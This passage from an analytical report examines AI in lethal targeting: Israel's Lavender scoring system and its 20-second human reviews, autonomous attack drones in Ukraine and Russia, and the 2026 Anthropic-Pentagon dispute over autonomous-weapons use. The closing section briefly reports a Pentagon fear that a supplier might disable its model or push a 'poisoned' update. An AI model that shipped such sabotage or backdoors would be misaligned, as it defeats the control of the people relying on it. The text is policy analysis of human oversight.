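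The method also gives the software no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from. A police officer who often telephones Hamas members can look a lot like a Hamas member. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the "known" militants in the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software may have flagged some civilians because its users had labelled similar people as militants in the training data.

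The IDF rejects this description. Its full reply, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies using any AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one. Kingsley gives the first claim some support, citing sixteen soldiers and officials who described databases, one code-named Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Both accounts could be true if scoring software fed a database. But the broader denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which a senior officer told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his unit ranked people and set a threshold.

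### The disputed figures

| What Abraham's sources said | What the IDF replied in 2024 | What Kingsley found |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | This is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack | Units searched for tens of thousands of low-ranking militants |
| About 10% of those marked were not militants | Analysts independently verify each target | Some entries in the databases were out of date, according to six officers |
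| An officer spent about 20 seconds checking that a junior target was male | Directives require an independent examination | Checks varied by unit, and in some a Lavender listing was enough |
| Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and over 100 for some commanders | Commanders assess each strike individually | An order on 7 October let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike |
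| The air force used unguided bombs on junior militants' homes | Unguided bombs are standard, and most munitions were guided | The air force ran short of guidance kits |

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The civilian-death limit has the best evidence, because the New York Times checked the content of the orders with officers who knew them. The IDF later acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintains that they remained lawful. Four sources gave Abraham the figure of 37,000. The 20-second figure comes mainly from one senior officer, called B., who was describing his own routine. In a later interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. He also openly calls the war a genocide.

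Differences in how units verified targets, reported by Kingsley, may explain much of the disagreement. Some officers would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF says this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Its written directives may well have required an independent check that some units did not make. But Abraham's sources describe an official decision, about two weeks into the war, to let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

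Abraham's sources also disagree on how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, which would put most of it before that decision. In the later interview, Abraham said the male-or-female check was the only one for many months. Neither account includes a number of strikes.

Evidence published since 2024 has added detail without resolving this. The Washington Post reported that an internal audit had found language errors in one system. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas members sometimes used *batikh* ("watermelon") to mean a bomb, and the software could not always tell what a conversation was about. Abraham later reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, including deaths caused by ground troops,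 so it is weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but it has not published a comparison that would show this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. When Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats on Lavender in June 2026, it still relied on Abraham's 2024 account for the review times.

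### What the figures would mean

The calculations below assume that the reported numbers are right, which the IDF denies. They also assume that officers reviewed each of the 37,000 names once, although the list grew and shrank and many people on it may never have been considered for a strike.

At 20 seconds a name, reviewing the whole list would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews. The three-minute figure is the shortest evaluation time in the Washington Post's report, as relayed by Yeni Şafak's *Israel's AI system used in Gaza attacks has decades of history*, though it isn't specific to Lavender. The two longest times are hypothetical.

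| Time per name | Total reviewer-hours | Time for 100 officers on twelve-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 5 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 31 days |

The length of the list did not force anyone to review each name in seconds. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. Three hundred of them could have spent an hour on every name in a little over ten days. They had other work, and only Arabic speakers could listen to the calls. But B. said he checked "dozens" of targets a day, and even 60 checks at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes of a shift. The shortage of time seems to have come mostly from how fast commanders wanted to strike. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said his unit lowered the threshold on days when there weren't enough.

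An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. The rate came from a manual check of a random sample of "several hundred" names. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

There are bigger reasons to doubt the figure of 3,700. The check took place about two weeks into the war, using the threshold in place at the time. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started listing police and civil defence workers. If the list reached 37,000 because someone had lowered the threshold, its error rate was probably higher than the sample's. The total also looks too high. If 90% of the names were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, when Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also covered, could make up some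 of the difference, and the estimate may have been too low. But the checkers may also have counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result, including people the law treats as civilians.

Any given non-member would still have been unlikely to be listed. If 3,700 of about 2.27 million non-members were on the list, Lavender wrongly listed about one in 600 of them. The total is large only because there were so many non-members who could be misidentified, just as there were many friendly aircraft that the Patriot could misidentify.

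Officers checked every recommendation, so *c* in the error-catching model was 1. But they checked only the target's sex, so the only error they could detect was a woman on the list. If a tenth of the 3,700 wrongly listed people were women and the officers noticed all of them, *d* was 0.1, and they would have caught 370 errors and missed 3,330. For men, *d* was zero, and according to B., most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer can tell a man's voice from a woman's in 20 seconds, but can't tell a fighter's voice from his brother's without something to compare it with.

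None of this shows how many people died, because a man on the list, rightly or wrongly, might never have been located or might have been out when the bomb fell.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The IDF's statement of the law on distinction is broadly uncontroversial. Members of an organized armed group such as Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, and Human Rights Watch accepts that attackers may strike a valid target at home if they follow all the other rules. The difficulty is showing that a particular person is a member. Affiliation with Hamas is not enough, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian.

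B. gave a serious argument for trusting the scores. He had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Human analysts also make mistakes, and the IDF has never published an error rate for its older, slower method. An accuracy of 90% would also easily meet Norway's more-likely-than-not standard.

However, the 90% is an average over the sample, and the accuracy for an individual target may be much lower. Suppose that 30,000 high-scoring names were 97% reliable and the 7,000 names nearest the threshold were 60% reliable. The whole list would be exactly 90% accurate. Yet an officer who approved one of the 7,000 would have odds only a little better than a coin toss, and that group would contain 2,800 of the 3,700 errors. These numbers are invented, but the scores would be of little use if names near the threshold were as reliable as those at the top.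 The example also suggests a remedy that would take little time. Officers could spend ten minutes on each of the 7,000 doubtful names in under 1,200 hours, or about ten days for ten officers.

The reported practice is hardest to defend under the duty to take feasible precautions. Better checks were evidently feasible, since some units waited to hear a man discuss his military role before confirming him as a target. An intelligence source who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that officers' time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on a junior militant. This choice about how to use staff could be reasonable if the alternative were to leave a dangerous person free to attack, but Abraham's sources called these men "garbage targets" and said there was a shortage of good bombs to use on them.

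The duty to verify also covers the moment of the strike. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed person appeared to have come home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, and warned that phone location cannot reliably establish who is in a building. Kingsley found that hours often passed between the last check and the strike. In one November 2023 strike, the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target, a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, had left.

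Officers often used a rough model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If half the phones in a sector were no longer in use, an officer looking at a house with twenty registered residents would assume ten were still there. But people also stop using their phones when the power fails, and they crowd together during a war, so the house might hold forty. Starting in November 2023, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model.

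The central question about proportionality is whether officers assessed each strike within the limit of 20 civilians or treated the limit itself as sufficient justification. Such a limit isn't unlawful in itself. American forces fighting the Islamic State also used limits, though theirs was typically zero for a low-level commander. The IDF says that below any limit, commanders weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm. Abraham's sources say that officers applied the number to every suspected junior militant without weighing each strike, so one that would kill nineteen people to reach one foot soldier needed no further justification. If that is right, officers did not make the proportionality judgement that the law requires.

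A mistake about identity also undermines the proportionality judgement. Killing a man who isn't a fighter brings no military advantage, so no number of deaths around him can be proportionate. An officer can assess proportionality carefully and still get it badly wrong because a 20-second check earlier in the process missed the mistake.

### Can such tools make attacks more lawful?

IHL does not forbid a database of suspects or software that ranks them, and such tools arguably help commanders obey the law. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) points out that software can combine more sources than any analyst, which helps with distinction, and can model the damage from a strike, which helps with proportionality. An army that knows more before it attacks can also take better precautions. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, told the Washington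 Post that finding an enemy's weapons faster makes wars shorter and less deadly.

The first part of this case is sound, but the benefit depends on how an army uses the time saved. If software cuts the time to compile a file from a day to an hour, the staff can spend the other hours checking it or compiling more files. RUSI judges that in Gaza the tools served speed more than accuracy. A source in the army's targeting division told +972 that his unit worked "like a factory" and that its members were judged by how many targets they generated. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people used to discuss each target, and a legal adviser signed it off. Software could have supplied that discussion with better evidence instead of replacing it.

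Small Wars Journal proposes three tests of whether a reviewer is really deciding. The reviewer must be able to explain why the system made its recommendation and where it tends to fail, have enough time for a legal assessment, and be free to reject even a high-confidence result. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His routine fails the first two tests. It probably fails the third too, since officers said they had to treat a Lavender listing more or less as an order.

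The units that listened for an admission do much better, even if their officers had no idea how Lavender worked, because they had independent evidence that could show the score was wrong. The explanation test therefore seems too strict as a universal rule. An officer who has heard a man arrange an ambush doesn't need to know why software flagged his phone. But when the score is the only evidence, an officer who can't explain it has no basis for judging the target.

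The duty to verify applies to each target, but when commanders studied the sample, accepted the error rate and authorized the list, they were making a decision about a category of people. A defender of the IDF could say that the real judgement took place at this higher level, and it was a human decision that a commander could answer for in court. But nobody who approved the list in October could have known whether a target's phone would be in his brother's hands by November.

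### Rules proposed for decision support

The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or the Gospel, so two of the groups campaigning for it have made separate proposals. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) sets out Article 36's position. The group wants states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist, and wants those rules to prevent such systems from serving as "the primary basis for life and death decisions". It also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems, and companies to be required to protect that right. It argues that states should be able to trace how a system produced a target, and should disclose which systems they use and what harm results.

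In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition it had co-founded, in calling for an immediate moratorium. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies it to any AI system, including generative AI, that forms the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met these conditions:

- **Data.** Targeting systems do not use unreliable data or data that someone gathered in violation of human rights.
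- **Control.** People keep meaningful human control over all military systems, at a speed and scale that users can mentally cope with.
- **Deliberation.** Life-and-death decisions are informed and deliberate, and never automated in practice.
- **Openness.** Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use and effects.

The organization also argues that an army that creates its own time pressure by choosing a faster targeting method should not legally be able to use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. This argument applies directly to the 20-second review. It is persuasive when the target is a junior militant asleep at home, but weaker when the target is a crew about to launch a rocket, because the enemy then sets the deadline.

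Article 36's "primary basis" test is the more useful of the two for separating good practice from bad. One way to apply it is to remove the machine's output from the file and ask whether an officer would still have grounds to attack. B.'s unit would have only a male voice left as evidence, while the stricter units would have a recorded admission. But Lavender had chosen whose calls those units listened to, and the test does not account for that influence. The IDF would also say that it already passes, since it describes its tools as only aids for analysts who verify everything themselves. Only an inspection of actual files could show whether the analysts do this.

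Both interim bans go much further than the test. Article 36's ban would stop software from recommending a rocket launcher in an empty field as well as a man in a family home, and would presumably cover much of what Maven does. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm already seen in real wars. Their argument is a reason to put the burden of proof on armies, but it is stronger against systems that score people than against those that recognize military equipment. Human Rights Watch's explainability condition could make its moratorium permanent for some systems, because in 2024 the organization described the machine learning in Lavender and the Gospel as impossible to check.

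Governments that rely on these tools are unlikely to accept a moratorium soon. Traceability and disclosure would require less of them, and would be worthwhile even if the other demands were not met. An army could show that its approvals were genuine, without revealing how its software works, by disclosing its review times and rejection rates, which are still missing for Iran.

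## Drones that complete an attack on their own

Lavender and the Gospel only recommended targets, so someone still had to order each strike. In Ukraine, many attack drones can finish a strike after losing contact with their pilots, and a few have reportedly selected their own targets. Such drones can both support an operator's decisions and attack autonomously, and changing the settings can be enough to switch between the two.

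### Why jamming encourages autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone normally watches its video and steers it by radio. Russian and Ukrainian forces both jam these radio links, and a drone that loses its link just before impact will probably miss. In late 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" he could have reached it without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relayed a Reuters report. The hit is evidence that the guidance worked, but it doesn't confirm that the target was a tank.

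Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that drones can find their way by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. This raises few questions about human control, because a drone can navigate to a place without choosing what to attack there. But the ministry also says that software takes over from the pilot for the final approach.

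Some of the pressure to use these drones comes from casualties. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months until his dismissal in mid-2026, told Kramer that "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible" (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

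Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot can see the video feed and steer until impact. This weakens the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary, at least for targets within reach of a cable. However, according to Army Technology, fibre-optic drones miss as much as 80% of the time, so lost radio links can't be the only reason that drones miss.

### Three ways to divide the decision

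Suppose an officer wants to attack the truck that pulled out of the barn with a long, covered load. With a **lock-on** drone, the operator picks this truck on the video, and the drone follows it to impact even if the link fails. With a **search** drone, the operator sets an area and a type of target, such as rocket launchers, and the drone picks which object to attack. A **confirm-first** drone also searches, but a person must approve each object before the drone attacks it.

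| | Lock-on | Search | Confirm-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | The operator | The drone | The drone proposes it and a person approves it |
| What the person knows at launch | Roughly where to look. They see the truck and its surroundings only later, when they lock on | The area, the target type and the time limit, but not which object the drone will hit | The same as with a search drone. They see the object later, in the picture the drone sends |
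| What can change before impact | People can approach the truck, or the drone can lose it and pick up another | Anything in the area, for as long as the search lasts | The surroundings, in the time between approval and impact |
| Whether anyone can stop the attack | Only while the link works | Only if the drone has a link and someone is watching | Yes, by withholding approval. Afterwards, only while the link works |

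Confirm-first drones depend most on the radio link, which has to carry a picture to the operator and the operator's answer back to the drone. Their designers therefore have to decide what the drone does if no answer comes. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can protect itself by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, it is in effect a search drone whose operator can veto an attack only while the link works.

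### Drones that follow a chosen target

Lock-on is the usual form of autonomy in Ukraine. A New York Times report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes systems that lock onto a target in the final approach and complete the strike without further human intervention. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, machine vision had been used on a large scale only for this last stage, after an operator had chosen the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as still "mainly human-in-the-loop".

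Nobody has published a reliable count of how many drones can complete an attack on their own. Fedorov says that drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties at the front, but this includes drones that people steer all the way to the target. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and has software that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The figure does not show how many of those Hornets picked their own targets.

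The best-known figure on hit rates comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Some of the gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots rather than from defeating jammers. *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, published by Euromaidan Press, reported that AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets, though the technology has probably improved since.

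A hit rate measures how often drones reach their targets, not whether those targets should have been attacked. Suppose pilots send out 100 drones, 5 of them at civilian vehicles by mistake. If one drone in five hits, the pilots will strike one civilian vehicle on average. If the hit rate quadruples, they will strike four. They will also hit four times as many lawful targets, so the share of strikes that are mistakes stays the same, but each mistake is far more likely to kill someone.

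Better recognition also lengthens the time when nobody may be able to intervene. CSIS says that software once recognized targets from 300 metres and now does so from an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If an operator locks on to the truck from two kilometres away and the link immediately fails, the operator can't call off the attack if a school bus pulls up behind the truck during those 72 seconds.

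The operator may also know less about the target than "picks this truck" suggests. One Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, of Radio Svoboda, that a pilot might not see a target that the AI had spotted a kilometre away and marked with a square. A pilot who locks on to that square has picked the target only in the sense that the officers in Gaza picked names from Lavender's list. The software serves first as a decision-support system and then guides the weapon, and the pilot's judgement in between may add very little.

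### Drones that search for their own targets

Evidence for search drones is thinner, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the claims. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (June 2026) relayed a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer described the test as a one-off, but it has a commercial reason to advertise what its drones can do.

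If the account is accurate, the drones had hardly any target profile, so what they hit depended almost entirely on the choice of area. Such an attack could be lawful only if the area contained no civilians and no soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Nobody could have known this for certain at launch, and people can move into an empty stretch of front line within minutes.

Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes a group of Ukrainian drones that chose when and how to attack. This description does not establish whether people had already chosen the target. Fedorov told Kramer that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that picks its own targets without a radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

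CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia's V2U drone is "likely" fully autonomous and that Russia kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts found that the V2Us they examined had no equipment for operator control but had enough computing power to recognize targets. The drones also appeared to select targets independently. "Likely" seems the right word, because the lack of control equipment shows only that nobody was steering, which would also be true of a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

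The most detailed case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular gas station and find a target there by itself, probably a propane tank. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

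Ukrainian investigators base their account partly on the fact that the drone had a camera but no antenna, and that none of the half-dozen drones flying together was transmitting. They also say they read the drone's unencrypted software, which contained images of the terrain and showed what kinds of objects it had been trained to attack. The software is the strongest evidence, because a camera and a computer could be there only for navigation. But only Ukrainian officials and experts have described the software. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but not the computer in the drone that killed Bubynets.

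Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS more carefully called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a fully autonomous system. Her description is easier to reconcile with the earlier civilian casualties that CSIS attributes to the V2U.

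Even if the Ukrainian account is right, autonomy may not have been the main problem. Local air-defence officials say that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. If so, the people who chose the gas station made the unlawful decision, and a pilot following the same orders could have killed the same three people. But a pilot with a working link could have steered the drone away on seeing Bubynets run, a chance nobody had in this attack.

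Kramer also reports the argument that such weapons could be safer than artillery shells, even if they sometimes make mistakes, because they check their targets before striking and a shell does not. This is a good argument if the drone replaces a shell that would otherwise have been fired into the same place, and if its software can recognize civilians as well as targets. The argument is much weaker if the drone replaces a piloted one, or lets an army attack places it would otherwise have left alone.

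Software that recognizes people raises harder questions than software that recognizes tanks, because a frightened civilian may run or hide just as a soldier does. In May 2026, Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology focused mostly on military equipment, and Fedorov said that the risks were "not as high as you think" (Kramer, 2026, *Enter the killer robots*). But the ministry was also offering foreign companies access to more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI, including footage of people running or hiding as drones close in. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall has been quietly testing software that singles out people, according to the report in The Lowdown Blog.

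McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 armies will have fully or partly removed people from decisions to engage targets. Partial removal is a safe prediction, since lock-on drones already carry out the last part of an attack alone. The documented cases from 2026 suggest that search drones are past the first trials but far from routine.

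### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts of autonomous weapons date the first attack on people earlier, to March 2020, when Libyan government forces used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Signal's *Terminators*, for example, calls this the first known case of "killer robots" being sent to track, target and kill people.

The claim comes from a paragraph in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that operators could use the weapons "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

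Those words describe what the weapons could do and how they were programmed. They do not establish that a particular Kargu-2 chose a particular person, or that anyone died as a result. A drone could also attack without a data connection by using lock-on, in which an operator picks the target and the drone carries on alone. "Find" suggests a search, but it is unclear from the wording what the drone would have been searching for or who set the limits. Sari adds that, even taken at face value, the account does not show that the drone itself developed the target, checked the intelligence and validated the target as lawful.

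The Libyan case is therefore weaker evidence than the Zaporizhzhia strike, where investigators claim to have read the software. It is best treated as a report that drones with a search capability reached a battlefield in 2020, not as proof of the first autonomous killing.

### One click before the strike

Ukraine's interceptors are the clearest examples of drones that attack on their own once an operator confirms the target. Ukraine uses them against the Shahed drones that Russia sends to attack its cities. One interceptor, SkyFall's P1-SUN Long, can detect an aerial target up to 800 metres away. After the operator confirms the target, the drone locks on, follows it and destroys it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). The article mentions dozens of confirmed hits but not the number of attempts, so a hit rate can't be calculated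 from it.

In June 2026 Fedorov announced that another interceptor had automated 95% of an engagement, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed drone. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the remaining step as a single click. The percentage refers to steps in the process, so it does not show how much of the judgement or responsibility, if any, lies with the operator who clicks.

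A click may well be enough human involvement when the target is a Shahed drone. It carries nobody, it is a military objective by nature, and waiting lets it reach a city. The main danger, which the Patriot crews also faced, is mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy weapon. An operator who used the same click to approve an attack on a person would also have to work out whether that person was a civilian, wounded or surrendering.

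ARI, an American AI policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems, which would probably exempt interceptors. The rule would at least make fully automatic attack an exception that someone had to justify. But even the 20-second checks reported in Gaza left little time for judgement, so a five-second minimum won't guarantee much of it.

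The proposal also can't help once the link has failed, because a person who can't see or stop the drone can't use the five seconds. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also the situation in which no person can correct a fatal error.

### What counts as selecting a target

Sari shows that states at the UN sometimes use "select" to mean only the final choice of what to attack, and sometimes to include the identification that comes before it. Sari also finds that states use "identify" in five senses, ranging from detecting that something is there to judging that it is a lawful target.

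Sari prefers the broad sense because people and machines share the selection in any realistic autonomous weapon. People choose the type of target, build the profile and set the area, and the machine finds an object that matches. No deployed weapon is likely to make the whole selection itself soon, since it would need something close to the computing power and intelligence files of a headquarters. Sari therefore wants states to ask which tasks people perform and which they hand to the weapon.

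To answer that, Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks. The table applies them to the three kinds of drone:

| Task | Lock-on | Search | Confirm-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information about the object | The operator, using the drone's video and other sources | Mostly the drone | The drone, and the person who looks at its picture |
| Judge how reliable the information is | The operator | The drone, using a threshold that people set | The person, if they have the time and other evidence |
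| Decide whether the target is lawful | The operator, for this truck | People, but only for the type of target | The person, for this truck |
| Confirm that the object about to be hit is the right one | The operator at first, then the drone | The drone | The person at first, then the drone |

Lock-on drones look the least autonomous. Sari does not count a weapon as selecting a target when people have already chosen the specific target, even if the weapon uses sensors to improve its aim. Directive 3000.09 would class a lock-on drone as semi-autonomous for the same reason. Suppose, though, that the chosen truck drives under some trees and a similar truck comes out the other side. If the drone breaks off, the operator's choice still determines what it can attack. If it may attack any truck that matches, it has become a search drone in mid-flight and could hit a truck the operator never assessed.

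Sari's example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, shows that users may control the boundary between lock-on and search weapons. Operators normally assign each weapon a target before releasing it. If the weapon can't find that target, the manufacturer says, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else. A government that buys a lock-on weapon may therefore be able to turn it into a search weapon by changing its rules and software, so assessing the hardware alone isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

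Before a search drone is launched, people can determine only that a type of object is a lawful target. The drone must then determine whether a particular object is lawful to attack, using features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Software may recognize the shape of a propane tank very accurately, for example, but the shape doesn't reveal whether the fuel is for an army. Sari says that a person or machine must also assess proportionality after the drone has found a specific target. A person could do this if the drone sent back a picture, but jamming may prevent that. A jammed drone could still break off its attack whenever civilians might be at risk, but that rule would be hard to apply if it also covered every civilian building.

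The Zaporizhzhia strike raises a different problem, because who selected the target depends on how broadly the target is described. If it was the gas station, people selected it and the drone only chose where to hit it, but if it was a propane tank, the drone selected it. A government could avoid the label "autonomous" by describing its targets more broadly, as a depot instead of a vehicle or a village instead of a depot, much as it could stretch the word "attack". Sari's four tasks help because they direct attention to the object the drone is about to hit, and a person who has chosen a depot has not verified every vehicle inside it.

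Confirm-first drones are the hardest case for Sari's approach. Sari thinks the broad sense of "select" closes the rubber-stamp loophole that worries some states, because it counts the drone's earlier work as part of selection. But Sari would also keep the exemption in the June 2026 UN draft for weapons whose users determine the "specific target or group of targets", and an operator who clicks on a marked truck arguably does that. The click could therefore exclude the weapon from the definition, even if the operator had seen only the square around the truck.

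## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disputed whether a supplier may forbid the use of its AI in weapons that choose and strike targets without a person. The dispute led to two lawsuits and a separate Pentagon contract for OpenAI. The published clauses and court records allow a comparison of what each side would have permitted.

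### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations until late 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar awards that summer. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

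That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memo for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

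Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

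At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful national-security uses apart from its two exceptions.

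OpenAI, which had dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024, reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The strikes on Iran, in which American forces reportedly used Claude, began the next morning. Hegseth signed the formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

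### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The results so far point in opposite directions.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
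| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, because Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Latest position | Blocked, though the government can appeal | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In his memo, Michael gave three main reasons for distrusting Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the appeals court's opinion. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses. It could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic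 might disable its software.

The evidence that Anthropic might shut down its model during an operation proved weak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users type. Amodei had also told officials before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation in question. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had narrowed their concern to the possibility that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

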